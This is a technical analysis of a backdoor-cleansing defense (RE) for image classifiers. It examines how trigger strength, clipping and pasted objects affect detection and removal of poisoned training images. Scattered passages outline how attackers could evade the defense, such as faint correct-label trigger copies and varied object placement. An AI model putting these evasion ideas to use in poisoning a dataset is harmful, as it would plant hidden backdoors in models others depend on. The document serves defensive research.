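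RE uses the same size test, but its higher π and its subtraction goal could both make the estimated pattern larger. With the same clean pairs as a baseline, the test would still detect the attack if the estimate were almost six times larger than 0.101 and contained nearly half of the trigger.

The experiment used one kind of trigger, which may be a favorable one. A chessboard added at low strength keeps its whole shape and position, whereas a pasted object replaces pixels and may appear in different places. The 2019 paper lists visible objects as a limitation. It also describes pasted-patch triggers that the detector caught only when it searched for patterns in the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. For those triggers, the smallest pattern that imitates the patch when added to the pixels may really be large.

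An attacker might also be able to stop weak versions of an added trigger from working. They could contribute extra images with a faint chessboard and the correct label, alongside the poisoned images with a strong one. If the network learned the difference, the search would need a stronger pattern to change the labels, and the attacked pair could then be hard to distinguish from the clean ones.

Even when the trigger is large, the size test fails only if every pattern that moves enough source-class images is also large, or if the search misses a small one.

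## How subtracting the pattern identifies poisoned images

After the size test raises an alarm, the defender has a suspected source class s, a suspected target class t and the estimated pattern for that pair, v̂. The subtraction test goes through every training image labeled t and subtracts v̂. It removes image x from the training set if the throwaway classifier no longer gives it the target label:

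f(clip(x − v̂)) ≠ t

The defender then trains the final model on the remaining images. In the car-and-truck attack, the test requires one prediction for each of the 5,500 truck-labeled images, which is much less computation than the 90 searches that precede it.

The new label can be anything except t. This matters when an attack has several source classes, because the defense keeps a pattern estimated from only one of them. Xiang and colleagues ran six attacks in which all nine other classes were source classes, with 60 poisoned images from each. On the wider of their two networks, subtracting one pattern per attack identified between 88.7% and 99.3% of that attack's poisoned images.

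The test judges each image separately and needs no estimate of how many are poisoned. The spectral signature defense, by contrast, requires someone to choose how many images to remove, and then removes those with the most unusual internal responses. Cluster impurity also looks for label changes, but it sorts the images into groups, blurs them to check for changes, and removes whole groups. On the smaller network, it found 96.2% of the images with the four-pixel trigger but also removed 55.6% of the clean target-class images. RE found 87.8% of the poisoned images and removed only 5.1% of the clean ones.

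### Why subtraction exposes a small trigger

If an attacker adds v to an image and the defender subtracts the same v, clipping is the only source of error. Xiang and colleagues give this bound:

‖clip(clip(x + v) − v) − x‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖∞

To see why, take a single color value x and a positive change v. If x + v is at most 1, nothing is clipped and subtraction returns exactly x. If x + v is greater than 1, clipping cuts off the excess, x + v − 1, and the restored value is too low by that amount, which is at most v because x is at most 1. Negative changes work the same way at the lower limit. With the faint chessboard, no restored color value is off by more than 2/255.

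The bound assumes that the defender subtracts the true trigger, v*, but the defender has only the estimate. Clipping never moves two values further apart, so the estimate's own error is simply added to the bound. For a poisoned image x′ made from a clean image x:

‖clip(x′ − v̂) − x‖∞ ≤ ‖v*‖∞ + ‖v̂ − v*‖∞

The first term is small if the trigger is faint, and the second is small if the estimate is good, but both can grow as the trigger gets larger.

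Even a perfectly restored image can be identified as poisoned only if the classifier doesn't assign it to the target class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the classifier wasn't trained on the original images, because Xiang and colleagues removed each one from the training set when they made a poisoned copy of it. They expect cleansing to be easier if the originals stay in, because the classifier would then have learned the correct label for each restored image, and the true trigger would score very highly in the search.

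In practice, subtracting a rough estimate of the trigger can be enough to identify poisoned images. In the attack with a trigger designed to push frogs toward the deer class, the trigger's L2 norm was 0.5. The estimate's reported squared error of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel implies an L2 error of 0.25, or 0.43 if the reported error is averaged over color values. Subtracting this estimate still exposed 96.4% of the poisoned images. The classifier labels a poisoned frog as a deer only because of the trigger, so the defender just has to weaken the trigger until the frog's own features determine the label.

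A clean deer image has no trigger, and subtracting a small pattern barely alters it. Subtraction still changes the predicted class of some clean images, since the search favors patterns that have this effect. In the frog attack, the test removed 6.5% of the clean deer images.

For small triggers, the test finds enough poisoned images to disable the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues retrained both networks after cleansing for each of their 18 main attacks on CIFAR-10, and the highest attack success rate was 4.9%. That was for the car-and-truck attack on the wider network, where 26 of the 500 poisoned images remained in the training set.

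### What an underestimated pattern leaves behind

A toy model shows what happens to the subtraction test when the search stops before recovering the whole trigger. The model uses invented numbers and doesn't come from the RE paper.

Suppose that the trigger has a fixed shape and only its strength varies. The network gives an image the target label whenever the trigger's strength is above a threshold τ. The search starts from zero and stops just above τ. A poisoned image contains the trigger at strength A, so subtracting the estimate leaves a strength of about A − τ. The image keeps its target label, and the test misses it, if:

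A − τ > τ, or equivalently A > 2τ

With τ = 3, the estimated pattern has a strength of 3. Subtracting it from a trigger of strength 5 leaves 2, which is too weak to activate the backdoor, so the test detects the poisoned image. Subtracting it from a trigger of strength 9 leaves 6, which still activates the backdoor, so the test misses the image. The size test gives the same result for both triggers because the estimated pattern has the same strength.

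If every image changed labels at the same pattern strength, the TPR would drop from 100% to zero as soon as A passed 6. Real images have different thresholds. When Xiang and colleagues corrected their earlier detector for classes that the network naturally confuses, they fitted a smooth curve to the share of images that changed labels as the pattern grew. With a single threshold, that share would jump from its starting level to 100% at one pattern size.

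Suppose instead that the thresholds are spread evenly between 1 and 5. The search has to move 95% of the source-class images, so it stops at 4.8. The test catches a poisoned image if the remaining strength, A − 4.8, is at most that image's threshold.

| Trigger strength A | Strength of estimate | Strength left after subtraction | Poisoned images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 100% |
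| 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 95% |
| 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 70% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 45% |
| 9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 20% |

The TPR now falls gradually, while the estimate stays the same, and so does the result of the size test. A stricter stopping rule would help only a little. If π were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the search would stop at 4.96 and the test would catch 74% of the images at strength 7 instead of 70%. If π were 0.8, it would catch 55%.

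The toy model leaves out RE's subtraction goal. If the trigger could vary only in strength, the search would stop at the same point with or without this goal. Real patterns can also vary in shape, so the subtraction goal may help the search recover more of the trigger. Poisoned images still affect the search when a strong trigger puts them far above the threshold, because the derivative of log(1 − p) with respect to the raw truck score is close to −1 for an image that the network labels as a truck with near certainty.

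### The threshold may rise with the trigger

The toy model also treats τ as fixed, so a network trained on a trigger of strength 9 responds to the same weak version as one trained on strength 5. But the threshold may depend on the trigger used in training. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied this in two-class linear classifiers by varying the strength of the training trigger while keeping the test trigger fixed. The attack success rate rose with training strength, then declined. Their explanation is that poisoned images with a very strong trigger are easy to classify, so training does little to make the classifier more sensitive to the trigger.

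They found the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a deep network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They poisoned 5% of the training images with a two-by-two-pixel trigger in one corner and averaged the results over 25 runs. In the toy model's terms, τ starts to rise once the training trigger is strong enough.

If τ rose fast enough to stay above half of A, the leftover trigger would never activate the backdoor. The formulas that Flynn and colleagues derive for classifiers trained with squared loss make it possible to work out how fast it rises. Let h be the average score that the classifier gives clean images in favor of their correct class, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For very strong triggers, the formulas imply that the typical threshold approaches a fixed share of the trigger:

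τ / A → h / (1 + h)

Since h is below 1 in this model, the share is below one half. With h = 0.8, a trigger of strength 9 has a typical threshold of 4. Subtracting 4 leaves 5, still enough to activate the backdoor. However, a search that has to move 95% of the images stops above the typical threshold, and the extra subtraction could expose many poisoned images. A rising threshold therefore makes the problem less severe but may not remove it.

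For the strong chessboards in the earlier detector's experiment, about 8% of the trigger's norm was enough to move most source-class images, so the threshold was far below half of the trigger.

Some networks may be much more selective. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) changed a trigger's appearance at test time without moving it, and found that the attack's success was sensitive to the change. If a network responded only to a nearly complete trigger, τ would be close to A. The search would then have to recover almost all of the trigger, and subtraction would work well. But the estimate would be nearly as large as the trigger, so the size test might miss the attack. If a network instead responds to weak versions of a large trigger, the attack is easy to detect but the poisoned images are hard to find.

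### What clipping destroys

A larger trigger also loses more information to clipping. Suppose a color value is 253/255 and the trigger raises it by 9/255. Clipping reduces the sum from 262/255 to 255/255. Subtracting 9/255 then gives 246/255, which is 7/255 below the original value even though the defender subtracted the right amount.

A trigger that adds 2/255 causes this problem only for values of 254/255 and 255/255, and the error is at most 2/255. A trigger that adds 9/255 affects every value from 247/255 up, with errors of up to 9/255. Photographs with a bright sky or a white background would be affected most. In a completely white area, adding a chessboard of positive changes has no effect because every value is already at its maximum. Subtracting the chessboard creates a darker mesh that was not in the original.

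This error probably does little to hide poisoned images. Where clipping occurs, subtracting the pattern removes more change than the trigger made, so values the trigger raised come out too low and values it lowered come out too high. Underestimating the pattern has the opposite effect, so a weak estimate may be enough to cancel the trigger at clipped values. In the example above, the poisoned image contains only 2/255 of the intended 9/255 change, so subtracting an estimate of just 3/255 overshoots the original value.

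Clipping could still cause a miss if the distortion made a restored car look like a truck. But any label other than truck is enough for the subtraction test to identify the image as poisoned, so the test can still work on a badly restored image.

### When subtraction changes clean images

Subtracting a larger estimated pattern alters a clean image more. If the search recovers only a small part of a large trigger, clean images are no more likely to be wrongly flagged than they would be with a faint trigger. If it recovers most of the trigger, subtraction alters every clean target-class image substantially, and the classifier may no longer assign some of them to the target class. The test then flags those images as poisoned, which raises the FPR, even though it may also be finding nearly all of the images that are poisoned.

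In the strong-chessboard experiment, Xiang and colleagues measured an average norm of 1.243 for clean pairs, but the subtraction test could start removing clean images at norms well below that. The test removes an image if it moves to any other class, which is easier than moving it to a particular one. Removing even a small share of the clean images would be harmful.

The size test limits this damage, because the false positive rate can rise only when the estimated pattern is small enough to cause an alarm but large enough to disturb clean images. For the networks in that experiment, a norm below roughly 0.59 caused an alarm, which is about twice the norm of the faint chessboard.

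A high FPR doesn't prove that the estimate is large, because the same trigger can produce very different rates on different networks. In the car-and-truck attack, RE removed 8.4% of the clean trucks with the wider network and 20.9% with the smaller one. The FPR was higher on the smaller network in all six attacks with one source class. Xiang and colleagues also tested a faint chessboard attack with three source classes on two other network designs, and RE removed 9.1% of the clean target-class images with MobileNetV2 and none with DenseNet.

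Removing so many clean images may do little harm to the final model. After RE removed about a fifth of the clean truck images, the retrained smaller network had a test accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 90.8% before cleansing. But these figures are averages over ten classes, and accuracy on trucks alone could have fallen further.

### Telling the effects apart

An underestimated pattern should lower the TPR without raising the FPR or making the attack harder to detect. An estimate that grows with the trigger should make detection harder and may raise the FPR, but the TPR should stay high. Xiang and colleagues tested chessboard patterns of increasing strength, including clearly visible ones. RE detected every attack, while the TPR fell for the stronger triggers and the FPR showed no steady trend. Since the size test raises an alarm only when the estimate is unusually small, the estimates can't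 have grown as large as the patterns for clean pairs. The results therefore fit an underestimated pattern much better than an oversized one.

These results don't show how much of the trigger was missing from the estimated patterns, or in what way, and the paper doesn't give the patterns' norms for these five attacks. The TPR could fall if a chessboard were recovered at a third of its strength everywhere, or at full strength in only a few patches, but the two problems would need different remedies. The toy model covers only the first.

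The results also don't rule out a contribution from clipping, which increases with trigger strength too. Subtracting the true trigger from the poisoned images would mostly separate these causes, but Xiang and colleagues don't report such a test. If almost none of the images were then classified as the target class, the misses would be due to errors in the estimated pattern. If many still were, the cause would have to be clipping or the classifier itself, which might have memorized some of the poisoned images with their labels. Comparing bright images with dark ones would help to separate those two, because the chessboard only raises color values and so doesn't cause clipping in dark images.

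## What the measurements show as the trigger becomes visible

RE's performance on the faint triggers it was designed for is the baseline for judging its results on strong triggers. Xiang and colleagues tested six triggers on CIFAR-10 that they class as imperceptible. Two cover the whole image and four change only a few pixels. They used each trigger in three attacks, with one, three or nine source classes, which gave 18 poisoned training sets. Each set contained 500 to 600 poisoned images, about a tenth of the images with the target label.

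Every attack targeted two versions of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network. The wider version has up to 512 filters (learned feature detectors) in a layer, and the smaller has up to 64. With no defense, the attacks succeeded on 86.1% to 99.9% of source-class test images.

RE detected every attack on both networks, with one false alarm on the 12 clean networks in the same comparison. The table gives the lowest and highest rates, in percent, over the six tests of each trigger.

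| Trigger | TPR | FPR | Highest ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-wide chessboard, 2/255 | 93.6–98.3 | 4.2–20.9 | 4.9 |
| Image-wide grid of separate pixels, 3/255 | 94.6–100 | 0.3–12.6 | 2.7 |
| Cross, 70/255 | 91.0–99.3 | 0.4–10.6 | 2.6 |
| Square in one color channel, 80/255 | 92.2–98.8 | 0–12.2 | 2.2 |
| Four pixels, about 88/255 | 83.0–91.5 | 0–5.1 | 3.5 |
| L shape, 70/255 | 98.4–99.1 | 2.4–16.7 | 0.9 |

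On average, RE found 95.6% of the poisoned images. It found fewer than 90% in only three of the 36 tests, all with the four-pixel trigger, and even in those the attack rarely worked after retraining. The retrained networks classified between 89.7% and 92.9% of clean test images correctly, about as many as networks trained on clean data.

### Defenses that examine internal activations

Xiang and colleagues compared RE with three earlier cleansing defenses. All three examine a network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute to produce a label. They rely on a poisoned car and a genuine truck having different activations because they get the truck label for different reasons.

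The spectral signature defense finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering compresses the activations to about ten numbers per image and splits each class into two clusters. If the clusters are far enough apart, it reports an attack and removes the smaller one. Cluster impurity allows more than two clusters and uses a statistical criterion to choose the number. It then blurs the images and removes groups whose predicted labels change.

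How well these defenses work depends heavily on the network design. The table shows the TPR, with the FPR in brackets, for the faint chessboard attack with three source classes on four designs. Both rates are percentages.

| Network | Spectral signature | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity | RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider ResNet-18 | 99.7 (8.4) | 98.3 (0) | 0 (0) | 98.0 (12.9) |
| Smaller ResNet-18 | 39.2 (15.7) | 61.2 (36.1) | 89.7 (1.9) | 94.8 (11.3) |
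| MobileNetV2 | 44.5 (15.0) | 84.2 (35.6) | 0 (0) | 93.0 (9.1) |
| DenseNet | 88.5 (9.7) | 85.7 (0) | 0 (0) | 88.2 (0) |

The comparison favored the first two defenses. Xiang and colleagues gave both of them the target class and set the spectral signature defense to remove 1,000 images, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones. A real defender would not know the target class or how many images were poisoned. When activation clustering had to detect attacks on its own, it missed more than half of the 18 attacks on the wider network, even though the researchers had chosen the most favorable threshold that caused no false alarms.

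Plots of the activations explain most of the pattern. On the wider network, poisoned and clean images form separate groups. On the smaller network and MobileNetV2 they mostly overlap, so a method that looks for two clusters tends to split the genuine trucks by type. The cluster it removes then contains many clean images, which is why the FPR is high in those rows.

Cluster impurity has the opposite problem. It models each cluster as a Gaussian with a parameter for every pair of activation values. The last layers of the wider network have 512 filters. If each filter yields one value per image, as in a standard ResNet, a second cluster adds about 132,000 parameters, and the target class has only about 5,600 images to fit them to. The statistical criterion penalizes extra parameters, so it always selects a single cluster. With 64 values, a second cluster adds only about 2,100 parameters, and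 the method works well.

RE is the only one of the four that works on all of the networks, though it isn't always the best on a given one. It uses the network's predictions and gradients, and doesn't need poisoned images to form a separate group anywhere inside the network.

### Making the chessboard stronger

In the supplement to the RE paper, Xiang and colleagues tested the prediction that RE would fail on perceptible triggers. They ran five attacks with chessboard patterns that changed color values by 1/255, 3/255, 5/255, 7/255 and 9/255. The two strongest patterns leave a visible mesh on the images.

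Everything else matched the chessboard attack with three source classes from the main tests. The poisoned images were 200 cars, 200 deer and 200 horses, all labeled as trucks, and the network was the wider ResNet-18. The table therefore also includes the 2/255 attack from the main tests. The norms are calculated assuming that the pattern changes all three color channels and that no value is clipped. The last two columns give the rates as numbers of images, out of 600 poisoned images and 5,000 genuine trucks.

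| Change per color value | L2 norm | ASR with no defense (%) | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | Poisoned images left | Clean trucks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.15 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 3.1 | 25 | 155 |
| 2/255 (main tests) | 0.31 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 12.9 | 12 | 645 |
| 3/255 | 0.46 | 99.6 | 97.2 | 8.4 | 17 | 420 |
| 5/255 | 0.77 | 100 | 89.0 | 7.7 | 66 | 385 |
| 7/255 | 1.08 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 12.2 | 105 | 610 |
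| 9/255 | 1.38 | 100 | 71.3 | 2.4 | 172 | 120 |

RE detected all five new attacks and identified trucks as the target class each time. Every p-value was below 10⁻³²³, against an alarm threshold of 0.05. The expectation of failure was therefore wrong about attack detection at every strength tested. RE probably succeeded because a much weaker chessboard than the attacker's is enough to change the labels, so the estimated pattern stays small. The p-values were all too small to store, so they can't show whether the margin was narrowing as the trigger grew.

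The poisoned images became harder to find as the trigger became more visible. Xiang and colleagues call the change "a slight drop", but the number of poisoned images left in the training set rose from 17 at 3/255 to 172 at 9/255. The last three steps lowered the TPR by 8.2, 6.5 and 11.2 points. The decline showed no sign of levelling off by 9/255, where the series stops.

The decline also began before the trigger became visible. RE missed 11% of the poisoned images at 5/255, a strength that Xiang and colleagues don't list as visible, and the miss rate doesn't change suddenly between 5/255 and 7/255. We would expect this if RE's performance depends on the size of the pattern rather than on whether people can see it.

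The drop in TPR is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper gives one result per strength, apparently from a single attack and a single trained network. The TPRs for the three weakest chessboards differ by about two points in no particular order, which gives some idea of the variation. The choice of network makes a larger difference. For the same 2/255 attack, the TPR ranged from 88.2% on DenseNet to 98.0% on the wider ResNet-18. The 89.0% at 5/255 is within that range, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But 71.3% is well below every TPR in the main tests, including those for the four-pixel trigger, and the TPR fell at each step from 3/255 up.

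The FPR followed no trend and was lowest at the two ends of the series. For the 9/255 attack, the defense wrongly removed only 120 clean trucks, which is consistent with a search that recovers only part of the trigger.

These results all come from one dataset, one kind of pattern and one network. A chessboard at 9/255 is visible, but it is still an added pattern in a fixed position, and far weaker than an object that covers part of the picture.

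### What the leftover images could do

The defender's aim is a network without a backdoor, so a TPR of 71.3% is sufficient only if the 172 poisoned images that remain are too few to plant one. If they are enough, the trained network is compromised even though the defense removed the other 428. Xiang and colleagues don't report retraining for the strength test, so whether 172 images are enough has to be judged from other attacks.

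The main tests did include retraining after applying the three older defenses. Those defenses often removed only some of the poisoned images, so the results help show how many are needed to keep a backdoor working. The table lists several attacks with three source classes and 600 poisoned images.

| Trigger | Network | Defense | Poisoned images removed (%) | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining (%) |
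|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, 2/255 | Smaller | RE | 94.8 | 31 | 1.1 |
| Chessboard, 2/255 | Smaller | Cluster impurity | 89.7 | 62 | 2.2 |
| Cross, 70/255 | Wider | Activation clustering | 87.2 | 77 | 93.5 |
| Four pixels, about 88/255 | Smaller | Activation clustering | 78.5 | 129 | 2.6 |
| Grid, 3/255 | Smaller | Activation clustering | 72.8 | 163 | 73.8 |
| Chessboard, 2/255 | Smaller | Activation clustering | 61.2 | 233 | 91.1 |

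For the faint chessboard, the backdoor failed with 62 poisoned images left and worked almost fully with 233. The 172 images left at 9/255 fall between these counts, closer to 233. The grid attack, which also uses a faint image-wide pattern, had a more similar number left, and those 163 images kept its success rate at 73.8%. However, its target class was horses, and activation clustering had also removed more than a third of the genuine horse images. The remaining poisoned images therefore made up about 5% of the target class, compared with 3.4% in the 9/255 case.

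The other rows show that the result depends heavily on the trigger. The cross still worked almost every time with 77 images left, while 129 images with the four-pixel trigger had almost no effect.

The number of source classes and the network also matter. In the car-and-truck attack on the wider network, activation clustering removed 88.4% of the poisoned images, leaving 58, and the attack still succeeded 26.7% of the time. In the strength test, which used the same network, 66 poisoned images remained at 5/255, so even that removal might not have been enough to stop the attack.

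All the chessboards in these retraining tests were faint. A strong trigger is easier to learn, so fewer images should be enough. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a different cleansing defense, provides some evidence. The researchers poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 with a chessboard, and the attack succeeded on 100% of test images. If the percentage refers to the full training set of 50,000, that is about 150 images. Their standard trigger has an L2 norm of at least 0.8, which corresponds to a chessboard of about 5/255 or stronger. In a test on the handwritten digits of MNIST, also with 0.3% of images poisoned, chessboards below that norm succeeded only 13.8% of the time.

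At 9/255, the strength test left more images than that, each carrying a trigger with a norm of 1.38. Lin and colleagues used a slightly different network, and their attack may have drawn on more source classes, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the backdoor would probably have survived RE at 9/255. At 7/255, with 105 images left, it might or might not have survived.

Xiang and colleagues describe a single pass of the defense, but a defender might recover by running all of it again on the cleansed data. If the leftover images planted a backdoor, the size test would probably detect it, and a second round of subtraction that again caught 71% of those images would leave about 50. The second round could also do worse, because the images that survive the first are the ones that resisted subtraction.

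### Large or visible triggers that caused no trouble

The strength test compares chessboards only with one another, and it would be easy to conclude that the TPR depends simply on the L2 norm. The cross in the main tests contradicts that. It adds 70/255 to all three color values of each pixel it covers, and a cross needs at least five pixels. Ignoring clipping, its L2 norm is therefore at least:

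√(5 × 3) × 70/255 ≈ 1.06

The norm of the cross is almost the same as that of the 7/255 chessboard, which is 1.08. The two attacks used the same network, target class and number of poisoned images, and shared two of their three source classes. RE found 99.2% of the images with the cross and 82.5% of those with the chessboard.

Xiang and colleagues count the cross as imperceptible because it changes so few pixels, but RE measures size with the L2 norm, by which the cross is as large as a visible mesh. The difference between the cross and the chessboard probably has to do with redundancy. A chessboard repeats the same small detail hundreds of times, so a faint or incomplete copy can be enough to change a label, at which point the search stops. A cross has only a few pixels, and if changing the label takes most of them at close to full strength, the search has to recover most of the trigger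 before it can stop. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the earlier finding that a search without the subtraction goal recovered only a patch of the chessboard.

The traffic-sign test used a plainly visible trigger, a yellow square that imitates a sticker. Xiang and colleagues took images from 12 classes of signs that call for caution, such as stop and yield signs, and relabeled them as a speed limit of 120 km/h. They poisoned only 30 images per class, 360 in total. With no defense, the classifier labeled 87.8% of the test signs with the square as speed-limit signs.

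RE detected this attack and found 99.7% of the poisoned images, all but one. It wrongly removed 4.8% of the clean speed-limit signs. After retraining, the attack never succeeded, and accuracy on clean signs was 98.6%, compared with 98.1% for the poisoned network.

This is the clearest evidence that a trigger can be visible without defeating the defense. It is weaker evidence about large norms, because the written description doesn't give the square's width. The square raises the red and green values by 60/255, so if it is n pixels wide, its L2 norm is about 0.33n. It would have to be at least five pixels wide to exceed the norm of the 9/255 chessboard.

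The square also only resembles a sticker. Xiang and colleagues made it by adding red and green to the image, in the same place every time, so subtracting the same amount of each restores the sign almost perfectly. Subtraction would not restore a sign with a real sticker on it, because the sticker hides the surface.

### An independent test

The results so far come from Xiang and colleagues, who designed RE and published it in *Computers & Security* in 2021. Lin and colleagues later compared that version and 11 other existing defenses with their own, RPP. RPP adds random noise to each image and flags those whose predicted probabilities hardly change, on the theory that triggers make predictions more resistant to noise than natural features do. Unlike RE, it needs a small set of trusted clean images.

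The experiments tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using a network very similar to ResNet-18, and averaged the results over several runs. The table gives RE's results, in percent, when all ten classes were the same size.

| Attack | How it works | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a chessboard | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Blend | Blends in a cartoon image at 20% | 90.8 | 8.9 |
| Trojan | Uses a pattern from a 2018 attack | 88.2 | 12.4 |
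| AdaPatch | Uses patches, designed to evade activation-based defenses | 82.3 | 10.4 |
| AdaBlend | Uses a blended image, with the same aim | 80.5 | 7.5 |
| ISSBA | Hides a different trigger in each image | 80.1 | 11.9 |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 78.5 | 15.0 |
| Sleeper Agent | Leaves labels correct | 66.4 | 9.0 |
| SIG | Leaves labels correct | 64.2 | 9.5 |
| Narcissus | Leaves labels correct | 14.3 | 5.8 |

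Lin and colleagues state in their appendix that the BadNets trigger in the first row is a chessboard, taken from earlier work by Xiang and colleagues, so the 92.1% is not evidence about visible patches. The name can mislead because Gu and colleagues' original BadNets attack used stickers and other small patches, and researchers often use the name for any pasted patch.

The comparison provides a rough check on the strength test. If it used the standard minimum norm of 0.8, the chessboard changed color values by at least 5.2/255. Xiang and colleagues' TPR at 5/255 was 89.0%, so the two groups' results agree to within a few points, even though the groups used different networks and the second group averaged several runs.

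The blended attack challenges the prediction more. Blending at 20% changes each color value by a fifth of the difference between the cartoon and the photograph. If the two typically differ by 0.3, the L2 norm of the change is about 3.3, more than twice that of the strongest chessboard in the RE paper. The change also varies between images, because it depends on the photograph. RE still found 90.8% of the poisoned images. Together with the cross result, this suggests that the L2 norm poorly predicts how well RE does on different kinds of triggers, even if it tracks the decline within a series of chessboards.

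AdaPatch comes closest to a test of visible patches, and RE found 82.3% of its poisoned images. That is slightly below the lowest TPR in Xiang and colleagues' main tests, 83.0% for the four-pixel trigger. But AdaPatch was designed to defeat other defenses, so it may have been harder to detect for reasons other than the patches' appearance. Without knowing the patches' size and opacity, we also can't compare their visibility with that of the chessboard patterns.

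RE's worst results have little to do with trigger size. In the last three attacks, the poisoned images already belong to the target class, and the attacker only adds the trigger. Removing the trigger from a poisoned truck image leaves an image of a truck, which should keep its label and pass the subtraction test, so the TPR of 14.3% on one of these attacks is about what one would expect. It is harder to see how RE detected around 65% of the poisoned images in the other two, and Lin and colleagues don't explain it.

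The older defenses also do better here than the RE paper might suggest. On the chessboard, activation clustering found 97.8% of the poisoned images with an FPR of 2.8%, better than RE on both measures, and the spectral signature defense found 93.1% with an FPR of 5.6%. In Xiang and colleagues' own results on the wider network, those methods also did well on chessboards. These results suggest that RE has no general advantage when the network separates poisoned images clearly.

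Lin and colleagues mainly studied unbalanced data, in which some classes have far more images than others. They shrank nine of the ten classes and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. RE's TPR on the chessboard fell from 92.1% to 73.9% when the large class was twice the size of the others, to 41.6% at ten times, and to 13.6% at a hundred times.

The first of these drops is large for such a mild imbalance. Halving nine of the classes lowered RE's performance by 18 points, not far short of the 26-point drop that Xiang and colleagues measured when they tripled the chessboard's strength from 3/255. Lin and colleagues explain that small classes give unstable pattern estimates and distort the statistics of the size test. That is plausible at a ratio of 100, where a small class has only about 50 images, but at a ratio of two it still has about 2,500, which should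 be plenty for estimating a pattern.

Part of the drop could come from undetected attacks, since each one leaves every poisoned image in place and pulls down the average. Lin and colleagues report only the TPR and FPR, so their figures don't distinguish attacks where the size test raised no alarm from attacks where it did but the subtraction test missed the images.

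## Why objects placed in a scene need a different search

Most published tests of RE use triggers that the attacker adds or blends into every image in the same place. An attacker who wants the trigger to look like part of the scene has to adapt its placement to each image, for example by putting a tennis ball on the grass beside one dog and on the floor beside another, or by fitting sunglasses to each face. Xiang and colleagues designed RE for added patterns and excluded such objects from its scope.

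### What subtraction does to a pasted object

Subtraction can't restore the pixels that a pasted object replaced, but the subtraction test can still work because it only checks whether the label changes. Suppose the ball were in the same place in every image and the estimate were perfect. Subtraction would turn the ball into a black disc, since any color value minus itself is 0, and the network might well recognize a chihuahua with a black disc beside it. Sunglasses are harder because they cover the eyes, which help identify a person. Even then, the test flags the photograph if the network picks any name other than the target's.

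The problem is worse when the object's position varies between images, because subtracting a ball from the lower left corner leaves a ball at the upper right untouched, and the network still responds to it. A pattern that removed the ball from every possible position would have to cover most of the image, and subtracting it would ruin the clean images too.

The object's size is also a problem for the search. No single added pattern reproduces the object exactly on every photograph. But color values are clipped to between 0 and 1, so adding 1 to any value gives 1 and subtracting 1 gives 0. A fixed pattern can therefore paint the same shape in fully saturated colors on every image, but its norm is large. For a seven-by-seven-pixel square, the L2 norm is √147, or about 12.1.

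Weaker changes would still be too large for the size test to flag if the alarm level is about 0.59, as calculated earlier for the strong-chessboard networks. A pattern that changes each color value by 0.3 can alter only three values, a single pixel, before it exceeds that level. RE might still detect the attack by finding a smaller pattern that activates the backdoor without resembling the object, but it has much less room to do so than it had with the chessboard.

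### Why the small-norm detector doesn't carry over

In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors*, Xiang and colleagues considered reusing their earlier post-training detector for objects and gave two reasons against it. One is that the defender would have to estimate the mask as well as the pattern. A search for an added pattern can start from zero everywhere, which leaves the images unchanged, but a joint search for a mask and its contents has no such natural starting point. A poor start can lead to a pattern that is unrelated to the trigger and covers an implausibly large area.

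The other reason is that pattern size would no longer separate attacked class pairs from clean ones. Even if the search recovered the tennis ball for the right pair, the ball would not be unusually small compared with the patterns for other pairs. Both reasons apply to RE, which has no mask and uses the same size test.

Measuring the mask's area instead of the pattern's norm addresses the second problem but not the first. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that looks for the smallest mask, caught only two of the nine attacks that Xiang and colleagues used to test their alternative.

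### How a network learns an object

The nine attacks cover five datasets and five network designs, and each has one source class and one target class. Xiang and colleagues made the poisoned images by pasting the object at random positions in many photographs and keeping the plausible results. A rainbow, for instance, had to be in the sky behind an airplane. The object also limits which source classes an attack can use, because a bird in flight would look odd in an underwater scene.

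At test time, Xiang and colleagues no longer required plausible placement and put the objects anywhere in the image, except for the sunglasses, which they fitted to faces by hand. The attacks succeeded on 84.0% to 99.3% of test images, while accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 1.2 points. The networks had learned to respond to the object wherever it was, a property Xiang and colleagues call spatial invariance.

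It depends on varying the object's position during training. In a variant of the butterfly attack, the researchers pasted the butterfly into the bottom left corner of every poisoned image, then tested the network on four groups of 1,000 images.

| Position of the butterfly at test time | Share sent to the target class (%) |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7 |
| One row of pixels higher | 47.8 |
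| One column of pixels to the right | 14.4 |
| Random | 4.1 |

This extreme sensitivity may be partly due to the training method. Xiang and colleagues used random cropping, flipping and rotation for only three of the nine attacks, none of them on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for the butterfly attack. With these augmentations, the network would have seen the butterfly in slightly different positions even though the attacker always placed it in the same corner.

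A fixed position also makes the poisoned images easier to find. If hundreds of images in a class have identical pixels in one corner, a defender could expose them by checking the pixel values there, without searching for a pattern. An attacker therefore has good reasons to vary the object's position, which defeats RE's subtraction step.

### Damaged objects still work, up to a point

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the trigger has to be complete. They cropped each object around its center, to 64% or 36% of its original size, before pasting it into test images. In a separate test, they kept the whole object but added random noise to it. The strongest noise had a variance of 1 on a color scale from 0 to 1, so clipping set more than 60% of the noisy values to 0 or 1. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

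| Object | Dataset | Poisoned images | Whole object | Cropped to 64% | Cropped to 36% | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | CIFAR-10 | 150 | 99.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 | 53.7 |
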